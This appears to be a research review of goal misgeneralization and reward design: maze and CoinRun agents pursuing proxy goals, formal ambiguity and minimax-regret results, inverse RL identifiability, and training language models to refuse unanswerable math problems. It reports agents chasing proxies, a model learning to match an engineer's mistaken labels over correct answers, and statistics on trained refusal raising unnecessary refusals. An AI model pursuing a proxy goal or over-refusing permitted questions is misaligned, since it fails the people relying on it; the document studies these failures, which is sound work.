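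- an object that shares only its colour has the value v × c² / (c² + s²)
- an object that shares only its shape has the value v × s² / (c² + s²).

In the yellow-line test, the first formula would apply to the gem and the second to the red line. If shape is twice as salient as colour, the gem gets 20% of the yellow line's value and the red line gets 80%. If colour is twice as salient as shape, the figures swap. The reward is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the agent chooses the gem or the red line.

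Agents that had learned to find one object and then a second still valued features of the first, even when the second shared none of them. When the current target is absent, an agent may therefore go to something that resembles an earlier target. The order of the two rounds of training could change an agent's final preferences, but a version of the model that ignored the order predicted the choices almost as well.

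Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so the study doesn't settle how much the seed matters. They argue that their many similar training histories partly make up for this. The argument has some merit, since their model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, which would be impossible if the seed alone determined them. But measuring the seed's effect would require repeating the training with the same history and different seeds.

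Brown and Young ask what an agent will do with unfamiliar objects. Their model can predict this without anyone deciding whether the red line or the gem was correct, so they mostly avoid the question of what the designer wanted.

### Planning agents that propose impossible subgoals

In the experiments described so far, the researchers removed the target, but some planning agents cause a similar problem for themselves. These agents contain a generator, a network that proposes states to aim for on the way to the final goal, and usually an estimator that rates how useful each proposed state is. *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) calls these states targets, but "subgoals" is clearer here because the agent proposes them, not the designer.

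SwordShieldMonster is a grid game used to study the problem. The agent must cross a field of lava, collect a sword and a shield, and then reach a monster guarding a treasure. Stepping in lava ends the run without a reward, and so does reaching the monster without both items. The agent can't put down an item it has picked up.

Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the latest account of this work and distinguishes two kinds of impossible subgoal. A permanently infeasible subgoal, such as standing on a square enclosed by lava or a picture of the grid with no agent in it, can't be reached from any state. A temporarily infeasible one is a real state of the game that the agent can't reach from its current state. For example, once the agent has the sword, it can't return to any state in which it lacks the sword.

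An estimator that was never trained on impossible states may rate them as close to everything else. A route through an impossible state then looks like a shortcut to the monster, so the agent heads for a state it can never reach. Zhao and colleagues call this a delusion, after the psychiatric term for a false belief that a person cannot reject.

The usual training method, hindsight relabelling, makes the error likely. It takes a recorded run and treats some state from that run as the goal, so the agent can learn how to reach that state even if the run failed. In a common version, the substitute goal always comes from later in the same run. Because the agent did reach it, the estimator is trained only on goals that can be reached. The single-target assumption usually comes from the reward or the choice of mazes, but here a similar assumption comes from the training records.

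### An evaluator that can reject a subgoal

Zhao's remedy is a separate network, the feasibility evaluator, that estimates how many steps the agent will need to get from its present state s to a subgoal g. After each step to a new state s′, training moves the estimate D towards

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

The term D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ achieves the subgoal, and infinite if the run has ended without achieving it. Suppose the evaluator starts with a wrong estimate that an enclosed square is 3 steps away from everywhere on the grid. No step can reach the square, so repeated updates raise the estimate to 4, then 5, and eventually to the network's maximum output, which was 16 in these experiments. The agent can then reject the subgoal and ask for another, or explore instead.

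This lets the evaluator represent "cannot be reached", which it could not do with the plain reward for cheese. The distinction is imperfect because the top value also covers reachable states that are at least 16 steps away.

The rule only works if impossible subgoals appear in the training data, so Zhao adds two ways of relabelling past experience. GENERATE substitutes subgoals that the agent's generator proposes, including nonsensical ones. PERTASK substitutes states from any earlier run on the same task. If the agent picked up the shield first in one run and the sword first in another, PERTASK can pair a state where the agent has only the sword with one where it has only the shield. The evaluator can then learn that neither state leads to the other. In the standard mixture, half of the substitute goals come from the same run, a quarter from GENERATE and a quarter from PERTASK.

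The ordinary half is important. Zhao and colleagues found that estimators trained only on GENERATE or only on PERTASK judged ordinary reachable subgoals poorly, and the agents did badly in new mazes. An agent needs some experience of impossible goals, but too much of it interferes with learning what is possible, as it probably did for the agents that practised mostly in unsolvable mazes.

Zhao reports eight sets of experiments, each repeated with 20 random seeds. In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the generator's proposals were permanently infeasible and about 5% temporarily infeasible. These rates compound for LEAP, one of the agents, because it plans a chain of subgoals and fails if any of them is impossible. If each of three subgoals independently has an 8% chance of being impossible, 22% of chains contain at least one impossible subgoal. The real figure could be higher, because the planner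 looks for short routes and impossible states can look like shortcuts. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 grid that Zhao used an 8-by-8 grid for it.

With the evaluator added, Skipper, an agent that chooses among several possible subgoals, made significantly more accurate estimates for both kinds of impossible subgoal. It pursued such subgoals less often and succeeded more often in new mazes with different amounts of lava. LEAP also improved. Dyna, an agent that learns from imagined steps, improved when the evaluator discarded steps that looked impossible. Zhao presents these gains as curves with 95% confidence intervals and gives no overall percentage. The best mixture depended on the game. Adding PERTASK alone helped Skipper most in SwordShieldMonster, while GENERATE alone worked best in a simpler game where the agent always holds both items and no subgoal is temporarily infeasible.

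All the evidence comes from small grids and a few types of agent, which Zhao acknowledges as the main limitation. Zhao also fitted the evaluator to DreamerV2, a more general planning agent, but lacked the computing power to produce results.

Every maze in these experiments also had a route to the treasure. The evaluator learned to reject impossible steps towards that goal, but nobody tested whether it would help an agent recognise that the final goal was unreachable. It would not have helped in the yellow-line test, because it checks only whether the agent can reach a target, and the agent could reach both the gem and the red line.

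## Training environments that fit more than one goal

In the yellow-line test, the agent had no target to find. An agent can also go wrong when every level contains its target, because another goal may earn the same reward throughout training. The reward function is then correct on every level the agent has seen, but it doesn't favor the designer's goal over the other one.

### The coin and the corner

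CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. On these levels, the agent earns the same reward whether it aims for the coin or for the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

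When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. They also estimated how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if it couldn't see it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end touched it more often than that, so they had not ignored the coin completely.

The CoinRun agent's two components learned different substitute goals. The critic predicts future reward, and the actor chooses the moves. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right all 114 times it got there. "Be next to the wall" describes the critic's goal and "move right" describes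 the actor's, and both goals fit the training levels.

The cheese-finding agents failed in a similar way. The agent trained with cheese only in the top-right corner still went there after the researchers moved the cheese. Other agents were trained with the cheese anywhere in a larger block around the corner, so going to the corner no longer earned the full reward. They still used location as a guide unless the block was quite large.

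These results date from 2022, but researchers still use the same arrangement. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a grid world where the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. The agent's policy is a decision tree that a person can read. After training on levels where the goal and lava were placed randomly, the agent solved those levels too.

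### When two goals have the same best policies

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines this ambiguity precisely. It describes a training environment by its variables, such as the positions of the walls and the cheese, and by a set S of probability distributions over those variables that the developers can use in training. The environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution in S.

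The corner mazes fit this definition. Suppose U rewards reaching the cheese, Ũ rewards reaching the corner, and either event ends the run. When the cheese is in the corner, the same routes are best under both reward functions.

Friedl and colleagues say that Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. Moving the cheese out of the corner has this effect, because the mouse ends its run in the corner without cheese.

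Their lemma is that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof has four steps:

1. Take an agent that follows an optimal policy for Ũ under every distribution. In the example, it always goes to the corner.
2. Under each training distribution, this policy is also optimal for U, so the agent earns as much reward as any agent could.
3. The lemma assumes a training procedure that may output any agent with optimal training behaviour, so it may output this one.
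4. Under the distribution where the goals diverge, the agent is still competent but does very badly on U.

The lemma follows mostly from its definitions, and the assumption in the third step is strong because real training procedures produce some agents far more often than others. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the outcome to the model's built-in tendencies and to random effects such as its starting weights. The lemma therefore shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Brown and Young address that likelihood by trying to predict an agent's behaviour from its training history.

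The same ambiguity can arise without a maze. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every training label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the data equally well, but they give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, the ambiguity disappears, but the specification now rewards the wrong goal, because matching the engineer earns more reward than being right.

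Shah and colleagues found a related failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model had to prompt for. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it prompted for the value of 6. The examples fit both "prompt for every unknown, then answer" and "prompt at least once, then answer". These rules produce different behavior only when there are no unknowns, which is another case of a missing target.

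The phrase "very badly" leaves some room for judgement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined what it means to pursue a goal but did not define what counts as low reward. Friedl and colleagues do not set a threshold either, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues specify how much return the agent must lose.

### When the goals differ on a few levels

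Training can produce the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't exactly match the intended one. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent on runs of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present and shields are useful, then tested it on runs of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept picking up shields and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer runs.

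The training data contained evidence against this behaviour, since the agent earned reward for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in a 25-step run. An agent trained on 100-step runs, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step runs.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse such cases level by level. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return by more than C. In their version of the maze, the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, and only the cheese ends the run early. There are four cases:

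| Maze | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Non-distinguishing | A shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese |
| Cheese elsewhere, both reachable | Distinguishing | The mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
| Cheese reachable, corner walled off | Distinguishing | The proxy goal ranks all policies equally, including those that avoid the cheese |
| Cheese walled off | Non-distinguishing | Every policy earns 0 and is therefore optimal |

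An unsolvable maze can therefore never teach the mouse to prefer the cheese to the corner.

This classification covers a case that Friedl and colleagues' definition excludes. Suppose there are two pieces of cheese, each three steps from the mouse, and one of them is in the corner. Going to either piece is optimal for the true goal, but only going to the one in the corner is optimal for the proxy. The two sets of optimal policies differ, so the environment is not ambiguous by their definition. The maze is still non-distinguishing, because going to the corner is also optimal for the true goal. The proof of the lemma would work here too, since its second step only requires that policies optimal for the proxy are also optimal for the true goal.

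### How a proxy can pass as nearly optimal

Ordinary training tries to maximise the average return over a fixed mix of levels, but it rarely finds the exact maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this by assuming that training may output any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

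Their first theorem is that if α is at most ε, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal on every level. In deployment, this policy's return is more than βC below the best return.

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in 99% of the training mazes and at most 1 in each of the rest. Its average return is therefore at most 0.01 below the best, which is within the tolerance of 0.02, so training may stop there. If 90% of the mazes in deployment are distinguishing, with C = 0.8, the same mouse loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average.

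Raising α above ε does not remove the problem. Suppose α is 0.05 and the cheese is three steps away in every distinguishing maze, so a mouse that misses it loses 0.81 at a discount factor of 0.9. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses 0.05 × 0.81 ≈ 0.041 on average, which exceeds the tolerance. But a mouse that goes to the corner in 49% of the distinguishing mazes loses only 0.0198 on average, which is within the tolerance. If it behaves the same way in deployment, where 90% of mazes are distinguishing, it loses about 0.36.

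A designer can't just choose a smaller ε, because ε represents how far training falls short in practice. Longer training should reduce ε, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that it helped a little. They tested longer training in a maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the mix, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents after 200 million steps. When those levels were rarer still, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the alternative methods did in 200 million.

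The theorem does not imply that training will find the corner-seeking mouse, since other policies also lie within the tolerance. The dish experiments show how much the policy that training finds can depend on details of the design. The network received the cheese's position on one grid of numbers and the dish's on six identical grids, which made the dish easier to learn about. With only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra grids made training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish, although the reward and the mix of levels were the same.

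### Training on the worst levels

The alternative is to judge a policy by its worst case. Under the minimax expected regret objective, an adversary picks the distribution of levels on which the policy has the highest expected regret, and training searches for the policy that minimizes this maximum. By the second theorem, any policy whose maximum expected regret is within ε of the smallest possible earns an average return within ε of the best on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

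The policy observes which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret everywhere. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could pick, including the deployment distribution.

For the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would pick a maze with the cheese three steps away and outside the corner. The mouse's regret there is 0.81, far above a tolerance of 0.02. The result would be the same whether such mazes made up one in a hundred of the original mix or one in a million, because the adversary does not have to keep those proportions.

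Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimax optimum. If the adversary misses the highest regret by up to δ, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

The guarantee can become much weaker if the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two closed doors and the mouse may open only one. For each maze, there is a policy that always opens the correct door, but the mouse can't tell which maze it is in. It minimizes its worst-case regret by tossing a coin, which gives a regret of 0.5. If we add a maze where the cheese is in plain view, the mouse could go to the corner half the time there, with a regret of up to 0.5. Its worst case would be no higher than before, so the objective doesn't reward it for improving. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement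 that keeps reducing regret elsewhere once the worst case cannot fall any further.

### How well it works in practice

No training method can search for the worst level perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two approximations with domain randomisation, the ordinary method of drawing levels from a fixed mix. PLR stores levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains on them. ACCEL does the same but also edits copies of the stored levels, for instance by moving a wall or the mouse's starting point.

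Both methods need an estimate of regret. The researchers tried a practical estimate, which subtracts the agent's recent average return on a level from the highest return it has achieved there. They also tried an exact calculation of the highest possible return, which is feasible in small mazes.

They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 levels, most of them distinguishing. Besides the corner and dish mazes, they used a third game, adapted from Langosco and colleagues, in which the mouse collects keys and earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collected every key wasted time.

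In the corner maze and the key game, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up around 10% of the mix. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. In the corner maze, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with less. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The researchers checked that the failing agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal, so general incompetence did not explain their failures.

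Each method except ACCEL with the exact calculation stopped working below a certain share, because PLR can only store levels it has come across and the edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese. When the researchers tried the cheese in 122 places, with the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, some agents that did well overall still missed it in particular places.

The worst failure was in the key game, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. An agent rarely opens all three chests by chance when chests are scarce. If it usually opens one chest on a given level and has never opened more, its estimated regret is close to 0, although its true regret is about 2. The method will then treat the level as mastered and discard it, even though it is one of the levels the agent most needs to practise. More editing made this worse because it gave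 the bad estimates more influence on the levels.

When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could move the cheese anywhere. This has the advantage that the designer does not need to guess that the agent will learn to seek the corner. But someone must still build a generator that can put the cheese in other places, and a designer who has never considered that the cheese might move probably won't build one.

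Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that trainers can produce distinguishing levels once something has identified them. They also assume that the reward is right on those levels, though they acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases. This second assumption holds in the corner maze, where the designer obviously wants the cheese, but not in the yellow-line test, where nobody had decided which object should earn the reward.

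### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer the reward function behind its behaviour. An observer who watches a mouse in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner can't tell whether it wants the cheese or the corner.

Langosco and colleagues compare this with goal misgeneralization, using a distinction from Amin and Singh. Some reward functions express the same preferences in different ways, as when one doubles every reward in another. Others express different preferences but produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far, and a new environment can reveal the difference.

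Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much the observer can learn. They assume unlimited data, so the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. An observer of the corner mazes would know less, because they would never see what the mouse does when the cheese is elsewhere.

Their results depend on how the agent's behaviour relates to its reward. One common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent sometimes takes any available action but takes better ones more often. The frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Skalse and Abate prove that such behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change, which are harmless in the environment where the observer learned the reward:

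| Change to the reward function | Harmless as long as |
|---|---|
| Potential shaping: give each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ | The discount factor γ stays the same |
| Redistribution: change the rewards for an action's possible results, but keep their expected value | Each action leads to the same results with the same probabilities |

In that environment, the inferred reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

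A perfectly optimal agent reveals less, because it never shows how it would rank two inferior policies. The observer can still recover the full set of optimal policies, but only if the agent takes each optimal action some of the time. If two pieces of cheese are equally close and the mouse always goes left, the observer can't tell whether the mouse would like the right-hand piece just as much.

The harmless ambiguity can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cheese, which lies outside the corner, and the discount factor is 0.9. Give the corner a potential of −100 and every other square a potential of 0. The shaped reward deducts 90 when the mouse enters the corner, adds 10 for each step it stays there, and adds 100 when it leaves. Counting from the step on which it enters, a mouse that stays forever gets

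−90 + 0.9 × 10 / (1 − 0.9) = −90 + 90 = 0.

Leaving after one step also brings the total to 0, since −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0. The corner is therefore irrelevant, and the mouse fetches the cheese as before. If the discount factor rises to 0.99, however, staying in the corner is worth

−90 + 0.99 × 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 900,

and the cheese is worth at most 1. An observer who inferred this reward from a mouse with a discount factor of 0.9 could not have noticed anything wrong with it. A new agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would use it to sit in the corner.

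Even a tiny change in the discount factor can be enough. At 0.901, staying in the corner is worth about 1.01, or about 101 if the potential is −10,000. Potentials can be as large as we like because they cancel out in the original setting.

Redistribution causes a similar problem when the results of actions change. Suppose a door is always locked. The mouse can't go through it, so a reward of a million for doing so would not affect its behaviour, and the observer cannot rule that reward out. If somebody unlocks the door, an agent trained on the inferred reward might ignore the cheese and go through the door.

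Skalse and Abate prove that no observer of this kind can guarantee a reward that still has the right optimal policies after either sort of change. The only exception for a change in the discount factor is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. They also measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both functions rank all policies alike, to 1. Whatever behaviour the observer sees, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, even if the dynamics change in only one state.

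These are worst-case results over all possible reward functions. An observer who expects people to have simple goals would dismiss a reward of a million for walking through a locked door. This is often reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about people that the behaviour itself does not support. The same assumption would not help with the mouse in the corner mazes, since "go to the corner" is at least as simple as "go to the cheese".

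Watching the agent in more than one environment can narrow the set of possible goals. Earlier work found that inferred rewards transfer to new dynamics if the observer has seen an expert act under sufficiently different dynamics. Because demonstrations are hard to obtain, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to choose them. Their method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations where they will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, and the rate does not depend on how many dynamics are available. In their experiments, the method significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

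## Rewards for the one correct answer, and questions that have none or several

Developers who train language models on mathematics usually base the reward on an answer key. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program compares that answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, tests replace the key.

This reward works as intended only if every problem has an answer and the program recognises every correct one. The second condition can fail even in ordinary training data. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reproduces a problem from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems. A pupil must speak for 30 to 45 minutes at 150 words per minute, and the problem asks for a suitable number of words. Any number from 4,500 to 6,750 is correct, but if the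 answer key stores only one, the program will reject the rest.

If a problem has no answer, no response can match the answer key. Developers normally leave such problems out, just as the designers of the maze games left out unsolvable levels.

### Why guessing is never worse

Let u be the probability that a problem has no answer, and p the model's chance of being right if an answer exists. A guess earns (1 − u)p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. If the model is certain that the problem has no answer, the two responses tie at 0, as all policies do in the empty maze.

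To see how this affects a trained model, Shi and colleagues made problems unanswerable in five ways. They treat all five alike, but the problems are unanswerable for different reasons, which are listed in the last column (added here).

| Change | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key information | A runner's parents give $10 for the first kilometre and double the amount for each later one, but the race has no stated length | Multiple targets |
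| Make key information ambiguous | A girl has "more than 20" white pebbles and half as many red ones | Multiple targets |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 0 minutes | Contradictory specification |
| Ask about an unrelated object | Three people share some marbles, and the question is how many a fourth person has | Missing target |
| Delete the question | The problem describes two sisters' ages and ends with "How?" | Missing target, since nobody has asked for anything |

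OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrote the DeepScaleR problems, using whichever change suited each one. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 300 and judged 86.93% of the changes correct. They agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.519), which is understandable because showing that an olympiad problem has no answer can be as hard as solving it.

The researchers trained four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 246 human-checked problems of their own, 600 word problems from the UMWP collection, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens live. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

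Standard training reduced refusals for every model on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, eleven of the twelve refusal rates were below 10%. The models had not been good at refusing even before training, so the ability they lost was modest.

### When refusing pays

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They also changed the reward so that only "I don't know" earns 1 on the unanswerable problems and only the correct answer earns 1 on the rest.

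Refusing now earns u on average, while guessing still earns (1 − u)p. Refusing is better when

u > (1 − u)p, or equivalently u > p / (1 + p).

If the model has an even chance of solving a sound problem, it should refuse once the probability that the problem is faulty exceeds 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. If it is certain to solve a sound problem, the threshold is one half. A model that is better at mathematics therefore needs stronger evidence of a fault before refusing.

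This reward encourages a model to say "I don't know" when a problem has no answer, but not when the problem is sound and the model can't solve it. Admitting ignorance then earns nothing, so the model should guess.

The results below compare standard training with training on the 10% mixture. GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems, and AMC23 contains 40 problems from a 2023 competition.

| Model | Refusals, own test | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC23 |
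|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

For the three larger models, refusals rose sharply and accuracy fell slightly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on AMC23 fell by the equivalent of about three problems out of 40. An unnecessary refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the drop may come from refusals, mistakes or both.

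The trade-off is worthwhile only if people ask unanswerable questions often enough. Judging by its results on the paper's own test and AMC23, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gains 88 correct responses per 100 unanswerable problems and loses 7 per 100 answerable ones. If every response matters equally, the new training helps when more than about 7% of questions are unanswerable. That threshold is lower if a confident wrong answer does more harm than an unnecessary refusal, as it often will.

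The SelfAware results are harder to interpret because all 1,032 questions are unanswerable, and the only answerable questions in the study are mathematical. Shi and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but a model that refused every factual question, including "What is the capital of France?", would score 1.00.

### How many unanswerable problems to include

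The threshold also suggests how the share of unanswerable problems in training should affect refusals. A model should refuse when the odds that a problem is unanswerable, u / (1 − u), exceed p. If it can't tell faulty problems from sound ones, the training mixture sets these odds. With 10% unanswerable problems, the odds are 1 to 9, so the model should refuse only when its chance of success is below 11%. With 30%, the cutoff rises to 43%, and with 50%, the model should refuse everything it isn't certain to solve.

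A model that can tell unanswerable problems from answerable ones does better, but the share of unanswerable problems still determines how much evidence it needs to refuse. If that share is 10% and p = 0.5, a suspicious feature justifies refusing only if it is more than 4.5 times as common in unanswerable problems as in answerable ones. If the share is 50%, the feature can be somewhat less common in unanswerable problems and still justify refusing. Raising the share therefore also teaches the model to refuse on weaker evidence.

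The experiments roughly follow this pattern. At a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions but averaged about 0.45 accuracy on answerable ones, compared with 0.55 under standard training. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 at every share, so it apparently distinguished the two kinds of problem well.

The 1.5B model barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but at 30% it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions with no clear loss of accuracy. It could evidently learn to recognize unanswerable questions, but 10% was too few. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses a model already produces occasionally. This model almost never refused a mathematical problem, so with few unanswerable problems it would rarely have received the reward for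 refusing. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The erased number

In the researchers' main example, someone writes consecutive positive integers, starting with 1, on a blackboard and then erases one. The remaining numbers have an average of 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The modified version leaves out that the list starts with 1, and the researchers count it as unanswerable.

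By this report's own arithmetic, the problem has exactly four answers. The average of the remaining numbers is 602/17, so if the list had n numbers, those n − 1 add up to 602(n − 1)/17. That sum must be a whole number, and 602 is not divisible by 17, so n − 1 must be a multiple of 17. The list therefore had 18, 35, 52, 69 or more numbers.

Erasing one number from a run of consecutive integers moves the average by at most one half. The full list's average must therefore lie between about 34.9 and 35.9, which leaves one possible starting number for each length:

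| List | Numbers | Sum | Sum after erasing | Erased number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 44 | 18 | 639 | 602 | 37 |
| 18 to 52 | 35 | 1,225 | 1,204 | 21 |
| 10 to 61 | 52 | 1,846 | 1,806 | 40 |
| 1 to 69 | 69 | 2,415 | 2,408 | 7 |

The next length is 86, and that list would have to start at −7, which is not positive.

The model with standard training assumed without explanation that the list had 18 numbers, and answered 37. This is one of four possible answers, but the model didn't mention that there were others. The model trained on the mixture wrote that the list's start and length were unknown. It then incorrectly claimed that infinitely many combinations would fit, and answered "I don't know".

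The new reward gives 1 to the second response and 0 to the first. It would also give 0 to "7, 21, 37 or 40", which is the best response available. The reward treats the problem as having no answer when it has four, so a model that worked out all four would score lower than one that gave up early. A single example can't show how many of the other problems have a short list of answers, but deleting a condition will often leave such a list, and the reward gives a model no reason to look for it.

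### Rewarding more than a refusal

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, replace the single reward for refusing with a scale. When a problem lacks a premise, a model earns

- 1.0 for asking for the missing information
- 0.6 for giving an answer that depends on the unknown quantity
- 0.3 for declining to answer
- −0.3 for answering on a stated assumption
- −1.0 for answering as if nothing were missing.

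Giving the four possible erased numbers would probably count as a conditional answer and earn 0.6, which is less than asking where the list started would earn. Asking may well be best in conversation, but in an exam nobody will reply, so giving the four numbers is more useful. The training doesn't distinguish these cases, because each exchange ends with the model's first response.

The researchers tested models on 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, scoring the five types of response 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. Qwen3-8B averaged 22.81 before reinforcement learning and 8.66 after training on answerable problems alone. It averaged 48.72 when trained to say "I don't know", as Shi and colleagues did, and 51.73 when trained with the graded reward. A model that declined every time would score 50, so the average alone is weak evidence that Qwen3-8B learned to ask useful questions. The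 larger Qwen3-14B reached 57.20. Qwen3-8B also lost less accuracy on GSM8K with the graded reward, scoring 91.50 versus 88.02 when trained to say "I don't know".

When Tong and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that it could reply "I don't know", it did so on 72.57% of the unanswerable UMWP problems before answer-only training and on 74.11% afterwards. On the problems from Shi and colleagues, the rate rose from 45.77% to 52.11%. The model had already undergone supervised training on the researchers' synthetic data, which may have made its refusals more robust. Answer-only training seems to have made it less likely to object unprompted but left it able to refuse when the instructions offered that option.

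A refusal is more useful if it identifies the problem. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for declining and for correctly stating what is missing. Their 3B model improved at both and still performed strongly on answerable questions. In the case of the erased number, such a reward would favour a response that mentions the missing start of the list over a bare "I don't know".

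### Penalising wrong answers

Another approach is to leave the reward for refusing at 0 and subtract λ for a wrong answer. On a sound problem, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p), which is above 0 only if

λ < p / (1 − p).

This is known as Chow's rule. If the problem may have no answer, (1 − u)p replaces p. With a penalty of 2, a model with a 90% chance of solving a sound problem should answer it, since answering is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If there is a 50% chance that the problem has no answer, answering is worth 0.45 − 1.1 = −0.65, and the model should refuse. Unlike the reward for spotting faulty problems, a penalty also makes it worthwhile to say "I don't know".

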